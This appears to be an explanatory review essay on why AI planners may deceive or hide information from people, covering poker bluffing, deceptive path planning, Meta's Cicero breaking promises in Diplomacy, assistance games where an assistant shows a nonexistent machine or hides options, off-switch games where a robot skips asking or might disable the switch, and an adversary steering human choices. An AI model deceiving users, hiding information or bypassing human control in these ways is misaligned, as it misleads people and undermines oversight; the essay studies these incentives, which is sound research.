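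A safety filter can still leave room for manipulation. Bajcsy and Fisac propose such a filter because a chatbot designed only for safety would be of little use. An ordinary policy chooses what to do, and the filter intervenes only when the chosen action would leave no safe way out. Within those limits, the ordinary policy can still predict people's reactions and exploit them. The filter blocks manipulation only if the manipulation could lead to a listed failure, and the list might include financial ruin or psychological harm. It would probably not stop the health assistant from leaving out the cough. Bajcsy and Fisac also warn that someone could misuse better models of how people and AI systems affect each other to manipulate users.

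The other gap is in the set of allowed replies. Bajcsy and Fisac let this set depend on what the AI system thinks the person knows. A designer might, for instance, exclude replies the person knows would be harmful. The system can then remove a dangerous reply from the set by warning the person about it. An exaggerated warning would work as well as an honest one, and the equation doesn't favour the honest one. The argument that a worst-case planner gains nothing from influence therefore holds only if its behaviour can't change which replies it considers possible.

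### Why a worst-case poker player bluffs

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is roughly the smallest game in which bluffing makes sense. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a deck of one Jack, one Queen and one King. The first player can bet one more chip or check (decline to bet). After a bet, the other player either calls by matching it or folds and loses the pot. After a check, the second player may bet, and the first must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

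Suppose the planner goes first with the Jack, which can't win if the players show their cards. Its opponent is equally likely to hold the Queen or the King. If she plays the equilibrium strategy, she always calls a bet with the King and calls with the Queen one time in three.

- If the planner bets against the King, it loses 2 chips. Against the Queen it loses 2 a third of the time and wins 1 the rest of the time, which averages 0. Overall, betting averages −1.
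- If the planner checks, the Queen also checks and wins, while the King bets and the planner folds. It loses 1 chip either way, so checking averages −1 too.

The bluff gains nothing on average when the planner holds the Jack, but the planner has to bluff sometimes to win more with the King. If it bet only with the King, an opponent with the Queen would always fold, and the King would never win an extra chip from her. When she holds the Queen, folding costs her 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against a Jack and loses 2 against a King. If a share p of the planner's bets are bluffs, calling averages 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2. This equals −1, the same as folding, when p is one quarter. So if the planner bluffs once for every three bets on the King, she does equally well by calling or folding.

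*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (Ganzfried, 2021) sets out all the equilibria. The first player bets the Jack with some probability between zero and one third, and the King three times as often. The first player can avoid bluffing only by never opening with a bet on the King either, but the second player must bluff with the Jack one time in three after a check. Ganzfried counts both bluffing and trapping (checking with a strong card) as deceptive parts of equilibrium play.

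In a two-player zero-sum game like this, equilibrium play is also minimax play. The planner prepares for an opponent who knows its strategy, including how often it bluffs, and makes the best possible reply. But she can't see its card. If she could, she would call every bluff with the Queen, and the planner would lose 2 chips instead of 1 by betting the Jack. The bluff depends on private information, which a robot avoiding a collision usually doesn't need to protect. Like the judge in the prosecutor example, the opponent knows the correct odds but can still misjudge a particular hand.

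### A weaker opponent removes the limit

A planner that expects a weaker opponent will bluff at a different rate. If the opponent calls with the Queen with probability c, betting the Jack averages −0.5 − 1.5c, while checking averages −1 regardless of c.

| How often she calls with the Queen | Average from betting the Jack | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.5 | Bluff every time |
| One time in three | −1 | Either |
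| Always | −2 | Never bluff |

The best response to an opponent who always folds the Queen is to bluff with every Jack. Worst-case planning had kept bluffs to a quarter of the planner's opening bets, because an opponent who noticed more frequent bluffing would call. That limit disappears if the planner predicts that the opponent won't call. But a prediction can also make the planner more honest, since there is no point in bluffing someone who always calls. The rows of the table differ only in the planner's model of the opponent, and its goal is always to win chips.

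*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates how much a player gains from an accurate model of its opponent. Against a simulated "nit", who bets and calls only with the King, equilibrium play wins nothing on average, while a best response wins 0.25 chips a hand. Against a "folder", who gives up whenever anyone bets, equilibrium play wins 0.144 chips a hand and a best response wins 1.

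They also trained a program to work out from earlier hands what sort of opponent it was facing. Against the opponents from its training, it won about 0.38 chips a hand. When they hid the earlier hands from it, its winnings fell to 0.09. Not all of the gain came from bluffing, because some of these opponents called too often. Nearly all of them also followed fixed strategies, whereas a person who noticed that the planner was betting every Jack could start calling with every Queen. The planner would then lose 2 chips on each Jack. Equilibrium play is safe from this kind of reversal, which is the main argument for it when the opponent can learn.

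### When talk is cheap

Suppose the planner could also say "I have the King" before it bets. If this made the opponent fold more often, the planner would say it when it held the Jack too, so a sensible opponent would ignore it. When goals are fully opposed, if reacting to a message helps the speaker, it hurts the listener, who can protect herself by not reacting.

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. The standard analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In their best-known example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver tries to choose an action that matches it. The sender wants the action to exceed the number by some amount b, and both players know this. If b is 0, the sender can report the number truthfully. If b is 0.1, the sender has a reason to exaggerate, and a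 message can credibly convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. Once b reaches 0.25, messages convey no information. The players in this example still share some interests, since both dislike an action that is much too high, whereas fully opposed players share none.

A bet is different because the planner can lose a chip by making it. An opponent with the Queen first thinks the planner is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. After an equilibrium bet, the chance of the King is three in four, so she does learn something from the bet.

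A worst-case planner therefore has little use for verbal lies, since the opponent it imagines won't believe them. But it does have a reason to keep its actions from revealing what it knows, which is why the first player in Kuhn poker sometimes checks with the King. Lying becomes useful if the planner thinks its listener is trusting. If the listener folds the Queen whenever she hears "I have the King", the planner should say it every time it holds the Jack.

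### Hiding a destination

Researchers have also built planners that move towards a goal while trying to stop an observer from guessing which goal it is. They do the opposite of the robot arm that swings wide to show which bottle it is reaching for. In one method, which *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) uses, the planner travels along the line equally far from the true goal and a false one, and turns towards the true goal late. In another, it heads for the false goal first.

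*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) considers a planner watched by friendly and hostile observers, each of whom can see only part of the area. The planner shows its goal where friendly observers can see it and hides it where hostile ones can. If it can't avoid a hostile observer's view, it may take the straight route, which makes its goal easy to infer but gives the observer less time to watch.

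Most of this work assumes that the observer doesn't learn. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated one that does. It saw roughly the first half of each route, guessed which of five goals the planner was heading for, and then learned the answer. Over 400 runs, older methods stopped working, and so did a planner that adjusted only after each guess, because it was always one step behind. Cao and colleagues' planner anticipated how the observer would learn and kept changing its routes. Its goal remained the hardest to guess, though its routes were slightly longer.

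These results are better evidence of how a planner can hide its goal than of why it would. Cao and colleagues reward their planner directly when the observer thinks the true goal is unlikely, so the motive comes from the objective. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) offers better evidence about the human model, because its attacker's objective doesn't include beliefs. The attacker tries to cross a line as far as possible from a defender. At each step, the defender can check the attacker's sideways position or its forward position, but not both. The defender assumes the attacker is following the minimax strategy, which avoids early sideways moves, so at first it rarely checks for them.

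An attacker that knows this moves sideways early. The average gap when it crosses, slightly discounted for time, grows from about 1 square to nearly 3. Even when the defender gets an accurate reading of the attacker's sideways position, it tends to dismiss the reading as noise. In further tests on randomly generated games, the attacker had no reason to leave the minimax strategy when the defender could see everything. The extra deception came from modelling the defender as having a blind spot.

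### Cicero and the value of a promise

The best-known test of honesty in a competitive game came in 2022, when Meta announced Cicero, a program that combined a planner with a language model to play Diplomacy. In this game, seven players fight over a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and they can break their promises. Over 40 online games against people, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

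Diplomacy players have some interests in common. Two neighbours who both want to attack a third have good reason to tell each other the truth, so even non-binding messages can carry information. Cicero also had to work with people as they actually play, so it based its predictions on records of human games instead of assuming worst-case play.

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest. They had trained it to write messages that matched the moves it was planning at the time, and it screened out messages that would damage its position, such as one revealing an attack. It was therefore meant to withhold information but not to lie. The researchers acknowledged that it sometimes changed its plans after making a promise.

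In a 2023 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues disputed the claim that Cicero was honest. They described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then promised England help if anyone invaded there. They argued that a change of mind can't explain this, because the plan with Germany came first. Matching messages to current plans also doesn't make a planner keep its promises, and Cicero made a new plan every turn. An ally who relied on its promises could therefore be misled even if each one was sincere when Cicero made it.

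## Does a planner that treats the human as a cooperative partner still have reasons to hide things?

Diplomacy players share some goals and clash over others, so Cicero could gain by misleading an ally. A planner with exactly the same goals as the human can't gain by making her worse off. But it may still achieve those goals better by hiding things from her, either because hiding is its only way of telling her something or because it needs to find out what she wants.

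### One reward, known to one player

The standard model of such a partnership is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and called it by the paper's title. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out what a person wants from what she does, assuming that she acts as if no robot were there. An earlier model by Alan Fern and others (2014) had a robot helping someone with an unknown goal, but treated her as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player in the game, which gives her a reason to teach the robot what she wants.

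In the game, a number or list of numbers, θ, describes what the human wants. The human and the robot both know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human knows its actual value. In every round, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot always aims to earn reward for her, without taking on her desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee, it should make her some, not want coffee itself.

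In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Under the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The human teaches and the robot learns because they share a reward, even though it includes nothing specifically for teaching or learning.

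Sharing a reward also removes the plate robot's motive for deceiving the human in ways that hurt her, because anything that lowers her score lowers the robot's by the same amount. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove incentives for deception, since the assistant's success depends on what the human really wants and not on her opinion of its work. Their argument doesn't rule out deceiving her when a false belief would raise the shared score.

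### An assistant that shows its errors

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the human and the assistant both see everything. It asks whether an assistant with exactly the human's goals would ever interfere with what she observes.

By their definition, an action interferes with observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without looking at the world again, but not the reverse. For example, anyone who has an exact temperature can round it to the nearest ten degrees, but no one can recover the exact temperature from the rounded one. The definition requires equal effects because an assistant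 sometimes has to choose between keeping her informed and getting the work done. (It has some rough edges. It ignores what she already knows, so blocking a fact that she saw a minute ago may count as interference.)

In the first example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, on a remote machine that isn't keeping logs. The installation works half the time. The assistant can switch logging on first, with no penalty, so that the human will see whether it worked. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which scores 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Not running it scores 0.

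Without a log, running the experiment averages −0.5, so she doesn't run it and the team scores 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and the team averages 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on and lets her see its failures. (Training on human ratings can reward the opposite.)

Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this for assistants without private information, meaning that she can work out everything the assistant observes from what she observes herself. Every such game has an optimal pair of plans in which the assistant never takes an interfering action and she takes what she sees at face value. If an optimal pair includes an interfering action, the assistant can take the more informative alternative instead. She can then blur the extra information herself, just as the assistant would have done, and act as she did before. Nothing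 else changes, so the new pair scores the same.

### Hiding packages to show which ones work

The result changes if the assistant knows something she doesn't. Suppose she types a command that lists the available versions of CUDA. Ten versions exist, but only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. Only the assistant can see which are compatible, and it can communicate only by removing versions from the list. She scores 1 if she installs a version that is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

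Suppose six versions are available and two of them are compatible. If she sees the full list, she has to guess and is right one time in three. If the assistant removes the four incompatible ones, any choice scores 1. Every optimal pair of plans in this game includes this kind of hiding. She doesn't need to know that anything is missing, because she only has to pick from the list.

Removing a version is interference by the definition above, since anyone with the full list could have crossed it out. But the assistant chooses what to remove based on what it knows, so if she knows its rule, she can infer from the short list that every version still on it will work. She couldn't have learned that from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, which compares whole policies instead of single actions. A policy is a rule for what the assistant does after each thing it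 might observe. A policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects but give more information to a human who knows the assistant's policy. Under this definition, removing versions at random is interference, but removing the incompatible ones isn't.

Doing nothing can also be interference at the policy level. Suppose the assistant knows that a door is locked. Trying the handle wouldn't change that, but the human finds out only if she sees the assistant try it.

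Emmons and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies with no interference at the policy level, even if the assistant has private information. The main reason is again that the human can ignore whatever she doesn't need. But there are infinitely many policies, so the proof has to rule out an endless chain in which each policy has a more informative alternative. It does this by picking, from the optimal policies at each step, the one that leaves her least uncertain about the world. A more informative policy with the same effects would leave her less uncertain still, so there can't be one.

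The assistant also has no need to remove packages if it can send her unlimited messages with no penalty. There is then an optimal pair of plans without any interfering actions. The assistant reports everything it observes, so it has no private information and the argument from the logging case applies again. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them. Their caution applies to a long compatibility report, but not to a one-line note that four incompatible versions have been left out.

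Another simulation tested how the amount of private information affects hiding. A human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers, and she sees only the first. The assistant sees the second number for some of the products and can only hide products from her. When it saw none of the second numbers, each product it hid lowered the team's reward. The more of them it saw, the more products were worth hiding. But it could still hide too many, because hiding a product also meant losing what only she knew about its value.

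### A false choice that reveals a preference

An assistant may also interfere because it needs information from the user. In the next example, she runs jobs on a computer cluster and has to choose between two machines. Some machines are built around graphics chips (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) from either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about which type of machine she gets and a little about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant must choose a machine for her. Getting what she prefers is worth 1 point in her own choice and 10 in the assistant's.

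Suppose that both machines on offer are CPU machines, one of each brand. The assistant can show them as they are, or it can make one look like a GPU machine. If her preferences are equally likely to go either way, the averages are:

- With the true display, she picks her favourite brand and scores 1. The assistant learns nothing about GPUs, so its later choice is a guess, worth 5 on average. The total is 6.
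- With the false display, her pick reveals whether she prefers GPUs. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, which is worth 0.5, but the later choice scores 10. The total is 10.5.

The assistant therefore does better by offering her a machine that doesn't exist. This is interference at the level of both actions and policies. It is consistent with the earlier proofs, because an honest plan with the same score exists. In that plan, she picks the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs". But they would have to agree on this code beforehand, and she would have to ignore which brand she wanted. If she picks what she likes best, every optimal plan includes the false display. This is true even if the assistant can send her messages, because she is the one who has the information the assistant lacks.

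The assistant doesn't need to interfere with what the human sees if the two can send each other messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in this case, there is always an optimal pair of plans in which the human chooses what she likes and assumes the assistant is honest, and the assistant doesn't interfere at either level. She can state her preferences and it can report what it sees, so neither has to use a choice as a signal.

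The assistant could just ask her. Emmons and colleagues agree that it should if it has one decision to make, but they have in mind assistants that make many decisions and would wear her out with questions. In their own example, though, if she answers a question and then sees the real machines, she gets her favourite brand as well as the right machine later, for a total of 11. The false display is better only if answering lowers her total by more than half a point.

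### Whether this is deception

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". They prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can keep calibrated beliefs, meaning that about 70% of the things she considers 70% likely will be true. She can do this because she can treat the assistant as another part of the world whose behaviour she understands. Interference then makes her less certain without making her wrong on average. Her beliefs can also stay calibrated if the policy changes over time by a rule she knows, or if she doesn't know the policy but has a calibrated idea of which policies are likely.

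The user may not know the assistant's policy, however. Suppose a real GPU machine is available on the cluster only half the time, but the assistant always shows one. A user who knows this thinks the GPU machine she sees is equally likely to be real or fake, but one who doesn't will be sure it is real and will be wrong half the time. When she is wrong, the assistant deceives her by the causal definition in the first section, because she acts on a false belief that the assistant doesn't share and that it gave her to influence her choice. If she had been certain to reveal her preference anyway, the assistant would have done better to show her the real machines. As in the tablet example, this is still deception even though the assistant is acting in her interest.

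The package list can be deceptive too. A user who thinks the list is complete believes that the hidden versions are unavailable, and she might have picked one of them otherwise. Her false belief does her no harm in the game. In real life, she might tell a colleague with different software that a version has been withdrawn, and the reward function doesn't count that harm.

Telling the user the policy would remove the false belief in both examples without lowering the team's score. The package user would still pick from the list. The cluster user would still do best to pick the kind of machine she prefers, because the GPU machine might be real. By contrast, the plate robot gained nothing from bringing one plate if the human suspected a bluff and knew that bluffs were common. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could tell users when they are interfering and let users override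 the interference. Their examples support this suggestion more strongly than the researchers claim, because the secrecy in them serves no purpose.

A user might also get used to an assistant's policy over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the human and the assistant each a learning method for a game they play many times. Their average reward approaches at least 63% of the best possible, and no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They learn faster if they agree beforehand on a code that links the human's actions to the assistant's policies. With the code, the average shortfall from that 63% after 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 instead of 0.1, leaving out constants. But these guarantees only cover reward, and a user could do well for years without finding out what the assistant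 was hiding.

### Teaching and literal humans

An assistant can also be wrong about what kind of partner it has. Suppose the cluster assistant thinks the human is using the code, in which choosing the first machine means "I prefer GPUs", when she is just choosing her favourite brand. If she likes Intel and the first machine is an Intel one, she will choose it, and the assistant will become certain that she wants GPUs.

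Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this kind of mistake. A literal human does what is best for the task in front of her, while a "pedagogic" human chooses what will best show the robot what she wants. The robot can interpret her behaviour either way.

Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and thinks there is an even chance that it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teaching human always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees the human use the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it lowers the chance that grass is allowed to one in three. If it assumes she is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden. If she is actually literal, the robot that assumed she was teaching is certain that grass is forbidden when it may well be allowed.

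Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared reward, a robot that mistakes a literal human for a teaching one scores no higher than a robot that mistakes a teaching human for a literal one. The literal robot's plan is the best response to a literal human, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with that human. A teaching human adapts to the literal robot, so the literal robot does at least as well with a teaching human as with a literal one.

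They then used data from 60 people who moved a character across coloured tiles online. Each of three colours could be safe or lose the player 2 points, and the robots had to infer from people's routes which colours were safe. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's points would be added to their own. The robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with the people playing for themselves than the literal robot did with the people who were teaching. Even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though this difference wasn't significant.

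This is partly because the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations, this kind of variation reduced accuracy to 90% for the robot that assumed people were teaching, and hardly affected the literal robot. Real people must have departed from the model in other ways too, because an accuracy of 90% would still have been higher than the literal robot's.

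Predicting people's actions more accurately didn't help either. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict actions better and still be worse at inferring goals. It may be more accurate only on actions that already make the goal clear, while getting the ambiguous ones wrong.

### Being able to correct the robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the teaching assumption. They ask whether a person can correct a robot that starts with the wrong idea. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. They have already stacked two, and the person and then the robot will each add one more. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one −1.

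Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot assigns that only a 25% probability. She puts her block at the side. A literal human who wanted the tall shape would have done this half the time, so a literal robot raises its estimate for the wide shape to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%. That is still below half, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had started on top, it would have completed the same shape by adding a block at the side, so she cannot get the wide shape with either move. This happens whenever the robot's starting estimate for the wide shape is below one third, however rational it assumes she is.

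If a robot assumes that the human is teaching it, it expects someone who wants the tall shape to start on top to make this clear. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, and finishes that. Starting on top takes no extra work here because the tall shape can be built in either order. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning gives the best possible result in one step if every goal has its own signal and signalling never makes the outcome worse. Many real tasks don't meet these conditions.

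They reply to Milli and Dragan that a robot of this kind gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The average scores in their example, when the wide shape has a 25% chance, show the cost of that control:

| | Literal human | Teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that reads her literally | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot that assumes she is teaching | 1.25 | 2 |

This order matches Milli and Dragan's proof. The robot that assumes people teach does better on average here if more than a third of them do. The two robots also fail different people. Everyone who wants the wide shape fails to get it with the literal robot, while the robot that assumes teaching fails only those who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side, and they can learn to start on top.

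### Partners modelled on real people

AssistanceZero, the system built by Laidlaw and colleagues, shows how much the choice of human model matters in a larger game. An assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the player can see the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The assistant learns to predict both the plan and the player's next moves, and searches ahead using these predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, including these four:

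| Human model | Error in predicting real players' actions | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisy-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planner that seeks the most reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The two models based only on reward built much faster than people and predicted them badly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Models that combined imitation with planning generally produced the best assistants, so Laidlaw and colleagues used one for their final system. In a study with real players, people rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed one or two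 misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant often removed the other misplaced ones.

The results don't test whether the assistant would hide anything, because both players can see every block. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that one change to the assistant's objective could be dangerous. While trying an older training method, they rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They note that this is no longer an assistance game, and that the assistant may gain by stopping the player from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

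Language-model assistants can also train with an unrealistic partner. Developers often have another language model play the user, and these simulated users tend to be more cooperative and write more clearly than real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare them. Training with a role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that partner, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance. Training with a model that had learned from real users' messages raised that preference rate to 58%. The study did not measure the assistants' honesty.

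Suh and colleagues again found that the mismatch did more harm in one direction. Assistants trained with role-played users did much worse with the more realistic simulator, while the assistant trained with the realistic simulator also worked well with role-played users.

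## What does a planner do with a human it expects to make mistakes?

The people in the previous section's examples mostly chose well from what they could see. Real people also make mistakes, and how a choice is presented affects how many they make. A planner that expects mistakes can therefore influence a person by changing how much detail she sees, which facts are easy to find, or the order of events. Even a planner that shares her goals has a reason to do this, because her mistakes lower its score too.

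In the noisy-rational formula, how often the human errs depends on β and on the gap in value she sees between the options. At β = 1, she picks the better of two options 98% of the time if the gap is 4, but only 73% of the time if it is 1. A planner can often change the gap she sees, even though it may be unable to change β.

### A summary that beats the manual

In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person typing a computer command has to add one of two settings, called flags. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag. Neither the person nor the assistant has private information.

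At β = 1, the two work out as follows:

- With the summary, she knows that the better flag is worth 4 on average. She picks it 98.2% of the time, for an average score of 3.93.
- With the manual, she picks the better flag 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1. Her average score is 3.86.

The assistant therefore does better by showing her the summary. This is observation interference, since she could have worked out everything in the summary from the manual. A perfectly rational person would score 4 either way, because she could ignore details she didn't need. But learning that little is at stake makes a noisy-rational person less careful, so she can't ignore those details.

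Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β above zero, there is a game in which neither side has private information and the assistant's best plan always involves interference, at both the action and policy levels. The proof needs only the flag example, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the human's choices as doubling β. At β = 0.5, flags worth 2 or 14 would give the same result.

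If the flags keep their original values, however, the best choice depends on β:

| β | Average score with the summary | Average score with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

The order switches at a β of about 0.77. At β = 0.5, she picks the 7-point flag 97% of the time with the manual and 88% of the time with the summary, so the extra detail helps her with the choice that matters most. At β = 1, she rarely gets the 7-point choice wrong even with the summary, and the manual mainly makes her more likely to get the 1-point choice wrong.

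This reverses the intuition that the least reliable people need the simplest information. To explain the example, Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual is more complicated and so easier to misread, but nothing in the formula represents length or difficulty. The score also leaves out her effort. If people take less care over small decisions because care is tiring, the summary makes her work harder on a choice that matters little.

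### Choosing for someone who chooses at random

Emmons and colleagues also varied β in the five-product simulation from the previous section. The assistant always saw the second number for two of the products, and every number was between 0 and 1. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When β was 0.01, which makes the human's choices almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products. In effect, it chose for her, even though she had more information.

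The averages for the two extremes follow from the rules of the game, if the assistant hides the products that it expects to have the lowest second numbers:

| Products hidden | She picks at random | She always picks the highest number she sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| One | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Four | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In both columns, the assistant's goal is for her to get the most valuable product, and only its expectation of how well she will choose differs. It leaves her four products to pick from when it expects her to choose well, and only one when it expects her to choose at random.

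### Whether to ask her at all

A planner can also avoid a person's mistakes by not asking her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is deciding whether to take an action but is uncertain of the action's exact value to the human, U. The robot can act immediately, which scores U, switch itself off, which scores 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for her.

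If the human is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot then never does worse by waiting for her decision, and it does strictly better if it thinks U could be positive or negative. If she presses the switch, the action would have been bad for her, so the robot has no reason to prevent her from pressing it.

If she makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh what it could learn from her against the chance that she is wrong. Its incentive to wait is:

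Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here p(U) is the chance that she allows an action worth U, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The robot waits if Δ is positive.

Suppose a household robot wants to clear some papers off a desk. This is worth 2 to her if they are rubbish and −4 if she needs them. The table shows the robot's average score for waiting, using the noisy-rational formula with high β for a reliable person. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define β the other way round.)

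| | Robot 80% sure they are rubbish | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| Wait, perfectly rational human | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| Wait, β = 1 | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Wait, β = 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| Wait, random human (β = 0) | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The robot that is 80% sure asks a person with β = 1 but not one with β = 0.25. The robot that is 95% sure asks neither. A completely certain robot would be willing to wait only for a perfectly rational human.

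A planner is sometimes right to deny control to a human it expects to make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident about what an adult wants will use the same reasoning to deny her control.

They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

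Δ = σ² × (how strongly her decision responds to U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge. The second is what it would lose if her use of the switch were unrelated to U. Greater uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait, but in simulations, making it less sure than its evidence justified lowered its average score. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

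### Bypassing a person who makes no mistakes

Human error isn't the only reason to avoid asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the human and the assistant each know something that the other doesn't. In one example, a perfectly rational human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy type, written for 1.0, or the modern type, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code scores as follows:

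| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing from being asked, so she allows the code only on version 2.0. The average score is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best plan is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. She still allows modern code only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses her on legacy code because the worst outcome, −5, can't happen there.

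Giving her more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking. The average score rises from 1 to 1.33, but she makes fewer of the decisions.

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who doesn't think about why the assistant is asking her. Giving her more information can lower the team's score, so an assistant that controls what she sees may have a reason to show her less.

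These results depend on the assistant being limited in what it can tell her. If it could tell her which type of code it had, she could make every decision correctly and the average in the first example would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can report everything it observes can always leave the decision to her without lowering the score. This is a reason to tell her the relevant fact before asking for permission, at least if she is likely to use it well.

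### Training a machine on a model of human choices

The planners so far used formulas to predict mistakes. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a neural network that learned from data instead. For each of three simple tasks, they trained the network to predict what people would do next. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the "adversary", to steer that network towards a chosen result. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

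In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether their choice had earned a reward. The adversary's goal was to make people prefer one of the squares. It decided beforehand which squares would give a reward each time, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the task. The human model was trained on data from 484 people. The adversary was then tested on another 157, who chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might produce without steering.

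The adversary did this without giving any false feedback. It assigned the target square's rewards when people were likely to choose that square, and used up the other square's rewards when they were likely to miss them. In one simulation, the human model tended to switch back to the target square after an unrewarded try at the other one. The adversary put a reward on the other square right after each such try, when the model was likely to return to the target square and miss the reward.

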